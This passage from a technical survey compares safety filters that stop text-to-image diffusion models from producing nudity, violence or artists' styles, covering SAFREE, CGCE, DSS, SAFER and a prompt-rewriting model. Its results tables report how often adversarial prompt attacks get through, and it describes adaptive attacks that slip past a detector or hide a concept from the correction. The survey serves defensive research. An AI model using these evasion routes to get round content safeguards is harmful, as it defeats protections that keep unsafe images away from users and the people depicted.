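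Yoon and colleagues support the concept subspace by comparing Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts with ordinary COCO captions. The adversarial prompts tended to be closer to the nudity subspace, and the images generated from them had higher NudeNet scores. This is a fairly easy test, because Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts by searching for text embeddings that carry the concept.

The paper does not specify whether the filter covers the end-of-text embeddings as well as the prompt's words. If the filter skips those embeddings, Li and colleagues' experiments with glasses suggest that the concept will often remain in them.

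### The two projections

SAFREE replaces the vector $p$ of each flagged token with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

The first operation, $I-P_C$, removes the part of the vector that lies in the concept subspace. The second, $P_I$, moves the result to the closest point in the input space, which consists of all weighted sums of the averages $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$. $P_I$ has the same formula as $P_C$, with those averages as the columns. Yoon and colleagues added this step because replacing a token with a blank or random vector disrupts the connection between the words and reduces image quality.

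For "battlefield", the first projection turns $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ into $(0.6, 0, 0)$. This point lies outside the input space, which is the plane containing the vectors for "foggy" and "battlefield". The second projection moves it to the closest point in that plane, about $(0.42, 0.24, 0.13)$. The new vector has much less gore and somewhat less landscape than the original, and it has gained some mist from "foggy".

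It still contains a little gore. Yoon and colleagues describe the new vector as orthogonal to the unsafe concept and inside the input space, but the formula guarantees only that it is inside the input space, because the second projection can restore part of what the first one removed. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety system from Alibaba, applies the two projections in the opposite order. In the example, this gives $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which has no gore but lies outside the input space.

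### How long the filter lasts

SAFREE uses the filtered embedding only for the first steps of generation and then returns to the original one, unsafe words included. The number of filtered steps is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

rounded to a whole number. Here $p$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, and $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the same embedding after projecting every token, flagged or not. The more the projection changes the prompt, the lower the cosine similarity and the longer the filter lasts.

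The range is narrow. If the projection changes nothing, the similarity is 1, and $\text{sigmoid}(0) = 0.5$ gives five steps. A similarity of $-1$ would give $10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(2) \approx 8.8$, or nine steps, but the formulas rule out negative values. Each token's vector is a weighted sum of the averages that define the input space, so it already lies in that space and $P_I\,p = p$. It follows that

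$$p \cdot p_{\text{proj}} = p \cdot (I-P_C)\,p = \|(I-P_C)\,p\|^2$$

which cannot be negative. The lowest possible similarity is therefore 0, where $t'$ is 7.3. The filter lasts five steps when the similarity is above 0.80, six when it is between 0.38 and 0.80, and seven below that.

Under this rule, the number of filtered steps differs between prompts by at most two, in a process that usually takes 50 or more. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to filter harmful prompts more strongly while leaving harmless ones almost unchanged. For "foggy battlefield", the similarity across both tokens is 0.86, so the prompt gets five filtered steps, the same number as a prompt with no gore in it. The rule relies on the early steps, which lay out the picture, to determine whether the concept appears.

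### The correction inside the image network

The third part of SAFREE, latent re-attention, works on the image side rather than the text side. It changes the features that the image network computes but not the network's weights. A Fourier transform rewrites these features as a sum of patterns, from broad to fine. The broad, low-frequency patterns hold the image's overall structure, style and colour.

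SAFREE computes the low-frequency values twice, once with the original embedding, $F(p)$, and once with the filtered one, $F(p_{\text{safe}})$. It then uses

$$F'_i = \begin{cases} s\,F(p_{\text{safe}})_i & \text{if } F(p_{\text{safe}})_i > F(p)_i \\ F(p_{\text{safe}})_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $s$ less than 1, and transforms the result back into features. This weakens broad patterns that the filtered prompt has exaggerated, which Yoon and colleagues say prevents overly smooth textures. (One sentence in the paper states the condition the other way round, but the formula fits the rest of the explanation.) Once the filtered steps are over, the two embeddings are identical and the correction has no effect.

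The complete method took 9.85 seconds to generate an image in 100 steps on an A6000 graphics card. Safe Latent Diffusion took about the same time, while models edited with ESD or UCE took 6.78 seconds.

### Results on adversarial prompts

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. They compared it with Safe Latent Diffusion and several weight edits. Among the edits, RECE is a closed-form method similar to UCE, MACE fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, and Selective Amnesia fine-tunes the model with techniques from continual learning. The first five columns give the attack success rate.

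| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% | – | 31.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 14.2% | 93.4% | 64.6% | 94.2% | 64.8% | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% | 50.5 | 28.5 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% | 76.1% | not reported | 30.7 |
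| Concept Ablation | 17.8% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 85.5% | 86.6% | 41.0 | 31.2 |
| UCE | 10.3% | 66.7% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 43.0% | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6.2% | 62.3% | 32.9% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

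SAFREE let fewer attacks through on all five sets than ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation and every setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. RECE was level with it on P4D. MACE let through fewer than SAFREE on every set, but it changed harmless images more, and those images matched their prompts less well. (FID here compares a method's images with those of the unprotected model, so a lower value means less change.) UCE preserved harmless images slightly better than SAFREE.

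Even with SAFREE, well over a third of the P4D attacks and more than half of the MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded. Yoon and colleagues do not describe an attack built to defeat their filter, and they acknowledge that prompts can get past it by implying the unsafe content.

SAFREE also worked on newer models. On SDXL, it lowered the attack success rate from 71% to 29% on P4D and from 50% to 17% on MMA-Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 3, the same rates fell from 72% to 27% and from 53% to 17%. It helped less against Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 3, where the rate fell from 65% to 43%. The CLIP score hardly changed on either model. On two video models, the share of unsafe videos from sexual prompts fell from 52% to 18% (ZeroScopeT2V) and from 76% to 30% (CogVideoX-5B), but 59% of the CogVideoX-5B videos from violent prompts were still unsafe.

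### Artists' styles

For styles, Yoon and colleagues showed each image to GPT-4o and asked it to pick the artist from five candidates, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They also used LPIPS to measure how much each method changed images in the other artists' styles. The table gives the results for removing Van Gogh.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised | Change to other artists' images (LPIPS) |
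|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 95% | 95% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 95% | 91% | 0.10 |
| UCE | 95% | 98% | 0.05 |
| RECE | 80% | 93% | 0.08 |
| Concept Ablation | 65% | 90% | 0.13 |
| SAFREE | 35% | 85% | 0.31 |

SAFREE removed the target style far more often than the other methods, but it also altered the other artists' images the most. When the target was Kelly McKernan, a living artist, recognition of McKernan's style fell from 80% to 40%, but images in the other styles changed almost as much as those in McKernan's (0.39 and 0.40). Yoon and colleagues point out that the other styles remained recognisable, and in most of the images they did. Still, a filter that detected only the target artist would have left those images unchanged. The relative threshold is a likely cause of the changes, since it can flag tokens in prompts that never mention the target.

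### What the projection contributes

An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares versions of SAFREE with different parts switched on:

| Version | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 98.7% | 95.7% | – | 31.3 |
| Flagged tokens replaced with blank vectors | 43.0% | 51.2% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Projection | 41.7% | 59.7% | 36.5 | 31.1 |
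| Projection and step rule | 46.1% | 59.8% | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Projection and re-attention | 41.0% | 58.8% | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| All three | 38.4% | 58.5% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Projection alone accounted for 57 of the 60 percentage points that the full method gained on P4D. The step rule by itself let a few more attacks through and improved the FID only slightly. Re-attention by itself made little difference to safety and clearly worsened the FID, though it helped when combined with the step rule.

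Replacing the flagged tokens with blank vectors worked about as well as projection on P4D and better on MMA-Diffusion, though image quality was slightly worse. Finding the right tokens therefore seems to matter much more than which vectors replace them.

This reading assumes that nothing else in the system was suppressing nudity, and it is unclear whether that is the case. Yoon and colleagues mention negative prompts in their account of guidance, but never state whether their own runs used one. Shin and colleagues write SAFREE's guidance formula with an ordinary empty prompt. On the other hand, Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, ran SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 with and without negative prompting and got very different results:

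| Stable Diffusion 3 | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 31.9% | 69.9% | 83.9% | 25.2% |
| SAFREE without a negative prompt | 30.0% | 60.3% | 76.8% | 21.6% |
| SAFREE with a negative prompt | 16.4% | 41.2% | 58.1% | 5.9% |

Without the negative prompt, SAFREE kept only a third of its benefit on P4D and about an eighth on I2P. Nguyen and Patel conclude that its reported success on Stable Diffusion 3 depended heavily on negative prompting. This may not hold for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because Stable Diffusion 3 has an additional text encoder of a different kind, T5, in which words that SAFREE does not flag can still carry the concept.

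Neither paper tests the negative prompt by itself, which would show how much the projection adds. This matters because the plain negative prompt in Choi and colleagues' tests let through about as many P4D attacks as SAFREE did, although the set-ups differed.

### Softer and more selective filters

SAFREE's threshold is all or nothing. A token just below it keeps its original vector, while one just above it gets the full projection. Wang and colleagues replace this with a gradual blend in SAGE, the part of *InGuard* that edits embeddings:

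$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat{p}_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the projected vector. The weight $\gamma_i$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token's distance ratio increases, and equals one half at the threshold. SAGE keeps the edited embedding for all denoising steps.

SAGE also edits fewer prompts. A small classifier uses the prompt's embedding to predict whether the prompt is risky and in what way. Prompts classified as harmless skip the filter, and a risky prompt is compared only with phrases from its own category, such as the 11 for gore. This addresses the main weakness of a relative threshold, but SAGE needs a trained classifier and misses whatever the classifier misses. On five recent image models, SAGE turned between 30% and 68% of unsafe images into safe ones, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE, and disturbed fewer harmless images on every model.

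*PurifyGen* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) also avoids a relative threshold, by comparing each token with a list of unsafe concepts and a list of clean ones, such as "modesty". It edits a token only if the token is closer to the unsafe list. The edit removes the unsafe directions, as in SAFREE, and also moves the token towards the space that the clean concepts span.

### Learning the subspace from images

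All these filters describe the target concept in words, which works badly for something like a painter's style. A model that no longer responds to "Van Gogh" may still produce images in his style when the prompt is "Starry Night". *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFER, which learns the subspace from pictures instead.

It begins with textual inversion, a technique that adds an invented word to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts its vector until prompts containing it reproduce a reference picture. SAFER puts this word into many different sentences, encodes them and applies SVD to the resulting embeddings. The objects in the sentences vary while the concept stays the same, so the strongest direction, $U_1$, should represent the concept. The projection that removes it is

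$$P = I - U_1U_1^T$$

The paper's argument for this assumes that the varying objects contribute nothing to the covariance of the embeddings because they are independent of one another, but independent vectors still have variance of their own. The strongest direction represents the concept only if the concept contributes more to the covariance than the objects do. It apparently did in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' examples, since removing the first direction eliminated Van Gogh's style and kept the objects, while removing any of the others left traces of the style.

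One picture rarely covers a whole style, so SAFER adds further reference pictures. It repeats the procedure for each new picture that is similar enough to the first and multiplies the projections together:

$$P = (I - U_1^i U_1^{iT})(I - U_1^j U_1^{jT})$$

If the two directions overlap, this product does not fully remove both, because the second projection can bring back some of what the first took out. SAFREE's formula for $P_C$ avoids this problem by handling all its directions at once.

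The added pictures helped in an ablation on Monet, although the evidence is only a few example images. A subspace built from the words "Claude Monet" failed when the prompt referred to his water lilies or to "impression sunrise". One built from a picture of *Water Lilies* worked for the water lilies but not for "impression sunrise", and one built from several paintings worked for both.

### Whether SAFER leaves the weights alone

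SAFER can work as a text-side method, because multiplying a prompt's embedding by $P$ requires no change to the model. However, its final step merges the projection into the cross-attention weights. If $W$ is one of the matrices that turn a text vector $e$ into a key or value, then

$$W(Pe) = (WP)e$$

so replacing $W$ with $WP$ has the same effect as projecting every prompt. In this form SAFER is a weight edit, similar in result to UCE. Chen, Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a user who downloads the model cannot simply switch the projection off. They also describe the method as needing no training, which is true of the image network but overlooks the optimisation in textual inversion.

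SAFER does not flag tokens, so it changes every prompt that has any component along the removed directions. A test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows this effect. The test erased each of ten everyday object classes in turn, then used a CLIP classifier to check for the erased object in images from prompts that named it or used a synonym, such as "jet" for "airplane", and for the other nine objects in images of those objects. The figures are averages over the ten classes.

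| Method | Erased object recognised | Erased object recognised, synonyms | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 84.1% | 67.4% | 98.5% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| ESD | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| SAFER | 8.2% | 8.0% | 91.1% |

SAFER blocked synonyms best, but MACE came close and did much less damage to the other objects. After SAFER erased cats, the classifier recognised only 86% of the other objects.

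The pattern was similar for Van Gogh. SAFER lowered the score for similarity to real paintings in his style from 0.89 to 0.30, the lowest of the methods tested, but the average score for other artists also fell, from 0.68 to 0.48. For nudity, NudeNet found 22 exposed body parts in SAFER's images from the most explicit I2P prompts, compared with 376 for the unedited model, 143 for UCE, 58 for ESD and 29 for MACE. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not compare SAFER with SAFREE or test it on adversarial prompts, so the only evidence of how well it handles indirect requests is its success with synonyms and famous titles.

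## Steering the whole embedding with a classifier or towards a safe target

SAFREE changes only the tokens it flags, so it works only if the other tokens carry none of the target concept. Nguyen and Patel argue that they often do carry it in models with the T5 text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. T5 computes each token's embedding using all the other tokens, so the embedding of a harmless word can include the meaning of the words around it. With the prompt "A woman naked posing for a photo shoot", SAFREE flagged the explicit wording but not "woman", and both models still produced nudity.

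Nguyen and Patel then made SAFREE project every token. The images showed some clothing, but the method still removed the concept only partly. Nguyen and Patel conclude that T5's vectors lie too close together for a linear projection to separate a concept from its context, though one prompt is weak evidence for this claim.

SAFREE's weak results on Stable Diffusion 3 without a negative prompt support the same conclusion. On FLUX, which has no negative prompt, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on P4D only from 78% to 75%.

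### How far a concept leaks into other words

Even in T5, meaning usually doesn't leak between words. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts for FLUX-schnell, kept the vectors of one word or expression, replaced the rest with padding, and checked whether the resulting image showed anything else from the prompt. In 89% of 15,950 pairs, it showed nothing else. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" carried no green. The other 11% showed leakage, as in "a pool by a table", where "pool" came to mean a pool table.

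However, a single leaking word can make a filter fail. If each of ten other words had an independent 11% chance of absorbing the target concept, at least one would do so in about two thirds of prompts. Traces of the concept too weak to show up in an image made from one word might also add up across several words.

In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the cross-attention values of some tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values for the prompt's words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those for the end-of-text embeddings worked better for nudity. In FLUX, neither reliably removed the concept.

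Leakage between tokens also matters for weight edits. *TEA* (2026) retrains the text encoder so that a prompt containing the target gets the same vectors as a harmless prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, limiting the training to the target's tokens raised the failure rate on one set of prompts from 1.2% to 28.3%, although it disturbed harmless images slightly less. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) cites token mixing as one reason an edit meant to preserve other concepts still changes them slightly.

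### Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure

Nguyen and Patel's own method, Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure (CGCE), judges the prompt as a whole and can change any of its vectors. The preparation takes two steps:

1. Language models write 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible except for the target concept, such as "A man gardening in his backyard" and the same sentence with a topless man.
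2. A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from their text embeddings. It has 0.5 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 9.5 million for T5, and training takes about 440 seconds.

The classifier compares the prompt with a short description of the target, such as "sexual, nudity, sex, porn, naked". It uses cross-attention, with the prompt's tokens as queries and the description's tokens as keys and values. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that prompt token $i$ gives to description token $j$, the token's importance is

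$$s_i = \max_j A_{ij}$$

A second softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the tokens, and a small network converts the average into a probability $f$ that the prompt contains the target. Every $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so no token can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another, and $f$ therefore depends on the whole prompt.

If $f$ is 0.5 or less, the embedding goes to the image model unchanged. Otherwise CGCE computes the gradient of $f$, which shows how to change the embedding $E$ to lower the probability fastest, and takes a step in that direction:

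$$g = s \odot \nabla f(E) \qquad E \leftarrow E - \eta\,\frac{\|E\|}{\|g\|}\,g$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each token's gradient is multiplied by its importance, so the tokens most related to the target change most. The process repeats until $f$ falls to 0.5 or the number of steps reaches a fixed limit. One or two steps are usually enough.

The step size $\eta$ matters more than this stopping rule. Moving the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affected the results, but 20% of P4D attacks succeeded with $\eta = 0.1$, against 4% at the chosen value of 1.0. Unless the small steps ran into the limit, this suggests that an embedding can satisfy the classifier and still produce nudity, and that large steps are safer because they overshoot the boundary. The best value also varies between concepts and models, from 0.15 for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 for nudity in some video models,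 and the operator has to find it by experiment.

To suppress several concepts, CGCE uses a separate classifier for each one and combines their gradients. Nguyen and Patel tested this on FLUX with 100 prompts that each asked for nudity, Van Gogh's style and a church. Nudity fell from 77% of images to 15%, the style from 86% to 7% and churches from 45% to 14%. They also combined 100 classifiers to remove 100 artists, and CGCE balanced removing those artists with keeping 100 others slightly better than MACE did.

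### Results and effect on harmless prompts

The table shows attack success rates for nudity. STEREO and EraseFlow are fine-tuning methods, and STEREO first searches for prompts that can bring the concept back.

| Model and method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | 36.4% | 75.7% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 97.2% |
| SAFREE | 12.4% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 44.7% | 81.0% |
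| MACE | 6.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 66.2% |
| STEREO | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 28.2% |
| CGCE | 4.6% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 27.5% |
| FLUX-dev, unprotected | 38.6% | 77.9% | 97.2% | 55.2% | not tested |
| SAFREE | 37.8% | 74.6% | 87.9% | 53.9% | not tested |
| EraseFlow | 10.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 9.6% | not tested |
| CGCE | 8.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | not tested |

CGCE is roughly level with STEREO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and far ahead of the other methods on FLUX. SAFREE does much worse here than in its developers' tests, where it let through 11% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks, so the figures are best compared within this table. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, CGCE had the lowest share of unsafe images on four of five prompt sets, so the ranking does not depend only on NudeNet.

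CGCE is also fast. On an A6000 graphics card, it took 2.76 seconds to generate an image, compared with 4.02 seconds for SAFREE and 2.73 seconds for a model edited by ESD.

Unflagged prompts pass through unchanged, so removing Van Gogh's style made no measurable difference to images in other styles. SAFREE and all the weight edits in the comparison did alter those images. The nudity classifier is less selective and would cause the embeddings of some harmless prompts to be altered. It flagged 7% of harmless COCO captions with CLIP embeddings and 11% with T5.

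Nguyen and Patel say these mistaken corrections are gentle because harmless tokens produce very small gradients. Their formula does not support this explanation, because it divides by the size of the gradient. Every step therefore has length $\eta\|E\|$ however small the gradient is, and at $\eta = 1$ the change is as long as the embedding itself.

The measured damage is still modest. On the 2,154 captions flagged by mistake, the CLIP score fell from 31.8 to 30.7, while FID improved slightly. But these captions explain only part of the loss over all 30,000. The overall CLIP score fell by 0.28, and it would have fallen by only 0.08 if the images for the other captions had been identical to the originals.

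### Dynamic Semantic Steering

CGCE pushes an embedding away from the target without specifying where it should end up. Dynamic Semantic Steering (*DSS*; Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first chooses a destination by finding harmless captions that otherwise resemble the target, so that the correction changes as little of the picture as possible.

A language model writes 256 descriptions of the target, and the software encodes them and reduces their embeddings to fewer dimensions. It then estimates how densely the descriptions cluster at any point $e$ by adding up a bell curve around each description $e_i$, where $h$ sets the width of the curves:

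$$\hat{d}(e) \propto \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|e-e_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The description at the densest point represents the core of the concept. The software moves from there towards lower density and stops when the density changes by less than 5% between steps. It then retrieves the closest captions from a COCO collection that excludes captions mentioning the target, and these serve as the safe targets, or anchors.

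For cats, the anchors include "pet dog with a simple cloth collar". For weapons, they include a long-handled broom by a wall, but also a man cutting something with a knife, so the filter is not perfect. Reducing the number of descriptions from 256 to 64 raised the share of test images showing nudity from zero to 9.5%.

DSS uses the image network, not just the text, to decide whether to intervene. It reads features from a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net and checks whether they are more similar to those of the target descriptions or to those of the anchors. Gong and colleagues tested this approach on prompts with unsafe wording that produced safe images and prompts with safe wording that produced unsafe images. Scores based on the text overlapped heavily between the two groups, but the middle-layer scores separated them with an AUC of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.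 Because the test included only mismatches, it does not show how often text alone would mislead a detector in ordinary use.

When the score exceeds a threshold, DSS corrects both the text embedding and the cross-attention features. Let $x$ be either one, $c_{\text{target}}$ the average over the target descriptions, and $c_{\text{safe}}$ an average of the anchors that gives more weight to those most similar to the current prompt. The correction is

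$$x' = x + a\,(c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{target}})$$

with

$$a = \frac{(x-c_{\text{safe}})\cdot(c_{\text{target}}-c_{\text{safe}})}{(1+\lambda)\,\|c_{\text{target}}-c_{\text{safe}}\|^2}$$

This value of $a$ brings $x'$ close to the safe average without moving it too far from $x$, and a larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the original. In the Steve Jobs example, $x$ is $(1, 0.4)$, a portrait with some glasses. With a target average of $(0.8, 1)$, a safe average of $(0.8, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the result is $(1, 0.08)$, so the glasses are nearly gone and the portrait is intact. If the safe average is instead $(0.3, 0)$, which is hardly a portrait, the result is $(0.76, -0.08)$, and the portrait loses about a quarter of its strength.

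DSS makes this check and correction at four of the 50 generation steps, spread over the process. An image took 2.39 seconds with DSS, compared with 1.85 seconds for a model edited with ESD.

On ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, sexual content fell from 69% of images to zero, cars from 89% to 3% and Van Gogh's style from 98% to zero. Violence was harder to suppress, falling from 85% to 36%, and weapons fell from 92% to 19%. The CLIP score on COCO barely changed, from 27.09 to 27.03.

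DSS does not change the model's weights, but much of its success depends on correcting the cross-attention features inside the image model, not just the text embedding. Correcting only the text embedding left nudity in 9% of images, cats in 8% and Van Gogh's style in 12%. Correcting only the cross-attention features did worse for nudity and cats but better for the style, leaving it in 4.5%.

### Other ways of choosing the words

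Two further methods also alter selected words but choose them differently from SAFREE. PurifyGen, by Cao and colleagues, alters a word if it is closer to the unsafe list than to the clean one, even if the word, like "street", has little to do with either. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PurifyGen let through 12.6% of Ring-A-Bell attacks, compared with 29.5% for SAFREE in the same table. But SAFREE's developers reported 11.4% for their method, so PurifyGen's advantage depends on which SAFREE result is right. On MMA-Diffusion, 55% of attacks still succeeded against PurifyGen.

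Similarity between words is also a poor guide when a prompt names a specific kind of the target concept, such as "poodle" when the target is "mammal". *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou et al., 2026) finds such words by following links in WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of other things. The method checks compound nouns as a whole, so "baseball bat" does not count as a mammal. For names that WordNet lacks, such as brands and many styles, the method uses CLIP similarity instead.

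Like its predecessor, Semantic Surgery, it then subtracts the direction of the selected words from the embedding. This can leave an adjective without its noun, so removing the car from "a blue car next to a dog" may produce a blue dog. To prevent this, the method adjusts the embedding three times early in generation to keep the remaining adjectives with their own nouns. With these adjustments, it takes about 1.3 times as long as Semantic Surgery.

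When prompts named the target indirectly, through related classes, the method left the target in 10% of cases, compared with 30% for Semantic Surgery and 81% to 84% for six weight edits. It also leaked fewer attributes, such as colours, onto the objects that should remain, with a leakage score of 38% compared with 52% to 61% for the weight edits. However, it did worse on a separate leakage score for the erased object, at 41% compared with 24% to 33% for the weight edits.

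### What a detector misses

CGCE leaves unflagged prompts untouched, so a prompt that its classifier misses gets no protection. DSS has the same weakness. A weight edit such as ESD-u does not rely on a detector, although it may still fail to remove the concept.

CGCE's training pairs determine what it recognises, and their labels are based on a prompt's wording rather than the image it produces. The instructions for the Van Gogh pairs require every positive example to include his name, so the positive examples may not include titles such as "Starry Night", and Nguyen and Patel did not test titles. For churches, the instructions give "A tall building with a bell tower" as an example *without* the target, although an image model could easily draw a church from it.

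The classifier generalises somewhat beyond explicit words. Nguyen and Patel used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 100 stories of about 60 words that suggest nudity without naming it. Without protection, 78% of these prompts produced nudity on FLUX, compared with 67% with SAFREE and 8% with CGCE. But Gemini also generated some of the training pairs, so stories from other sources may be harder to detect.

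Nguyen and Patel do not report an attack that searches for prompts their classifier would accept. Gong and colleagues built attacks of this kind against DSS. One lowers the detector's score so that DSS makes no correction. Another hides the concept in directions at right angles to the correction, where moving $x$ towards the safe average cannot remove it. The attacker knows how the defence works but can change only the prompt or its embedding.

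| Target concept | Attack aimed at | Attacks that succeeded | Missed by the detector | Detected but not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Detector | 17.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Sexual content | Correction | 25.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Weapons | Detector | 30.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Weapons | Correction | 43.5% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | Detector | 13.5% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | Correction | 18.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% |

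DSS still blocked most of these prompts, which succeeded at least 93% of the time without it. For sexual content and weapons, attacking the correction worked better than evading the detector, which suggests that a more accurate detector alone would not be enough. The choice of safe target also matters a lot under attack. When Gong and colleagues replaced the nearby anchors with one generic safe target, the attack on the correction succeeded 76% to 90% of the time. On ordinary prompts, replacing every anchor with an unrelated caption raised failures only from zero to 5.6%.

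If CGCE's classifier misses a prompt, the provider can add similar examples to the training data and retrain the classifier, which takes minutes and leaves the image model unchanged. But someone has to notice the miss first, and an attacker has no reason to report it.

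## Rewriting prompts with a reward model

A company that builds a product on someone else's image generator often can't reach the text embedding and can change only the prompt. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, POSI, to rewrite an unsafe prompt into one that should produce a harmless image while keeping the acceptable part of the request.

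A general-purpose chatbot could also rewrite prompts, but it relies on their wording, and many I2P prompts produce unsafe images without containing an unsafe word. POSI therefore also learns from the images its rewrites produce.

### The three stages

All the training prompts come from I2P. Wu and colleagues set aside 300 of its 4,703 prompts for testing, 50 from each category except hate, and used the rest as follows:

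1. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes clean versions of 3,561 unsafe prompts. The instruction gives it the role of "Granny Wolf", who enjoys making toxic prompts harmless, tells it to change only the harmful words, and provides five examples.
2. LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, learns to produce the same rewrites. Training raises the probability that LLaMA gives to GPT-3.5's version when it receives the original. This takes about an hour on one A6000 graphics card.
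3. Reinforcement learning improves the rewriter on the remaining 842 prompts. LLaMA rewrites a prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates ten images from the result, and a formula turns those images into a reward. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-reward rewrites more likely, in small steps that keep training stable. One pass through the prompts takes 52 updates and about six hours.

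The third stage uses only the generator's images, so it doesn't need the model's weights or gradients. In principle, a company could train a rewriter against a closed service for the price of about 8,400 images.

The examples in the first stage encourage more editing than safety requires. One changes "a bad apple" on a white table to "a normal apple", and another makes a robot policeman unarmed. Neither original prompt seems likely to produce an offensive image. LLaMA then learns from thousands of rewrites written under this instruction.

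### The reward

Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the rewrite and $i$ an image generated from the rewrite. The reward is

$$R = 5 - 5\,f_{\text{Q16}}(i) + \min\big(0.31,\; f_{\text{CLIP}}(x, i)\big) - \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x'|x)}{\pi_{\text{first}}(x'|x)}$$

with the terms that depend on $i$ averaged over the ten images.

The safety part is $5 - 5f_{\text{Q16}}$, where $f_{\text{Q16}}$ is the Q16 classifier's confidence that the image is inappropriate. It falls from 5 to 0 as that confidence rises from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues chose the factor of 5 because it kept the reward from oscillating much during training.

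The fidelity part is the CLIP similarity between the image and the *original* prompt, so a rewrite scores well if its image still resembles what the user asked for. This part can't exceed 0.31.

The last part penalises drift from the first-stage model, which is LLaMA after it has learned from GPT-3.5's examples. It compares the rewrite's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, with its probability under the first-stage model, $\pi_{\text{first}}$. Without a penalty, the rewriter might produce meaningless strings that happen to score well. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.02. Wu and colleagues call this a KL penalty, but KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, while their formula uses the ratio itself.

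Two invented rewrites of "a soldier with a bleeding wound, oil painting" show how the parts compare:

| Rewrite | Q16 score | CLIP similarity | Safety | Fidelity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a soldier with a bandaged arm, oil painting" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 3.50 | 0.29 | 3.79 |
| "a sunny meadow, oil painting" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 4.90 |

The meadow gets a much higher reward, although it leaves out almost everything the user wanted. Safety can add up to 5 to the reward and fidelity up to 0.31, so safety can count about 16 times as much. Losing all fidelity lowers the reward no more than a 0.062 rise in the Q16 score does.

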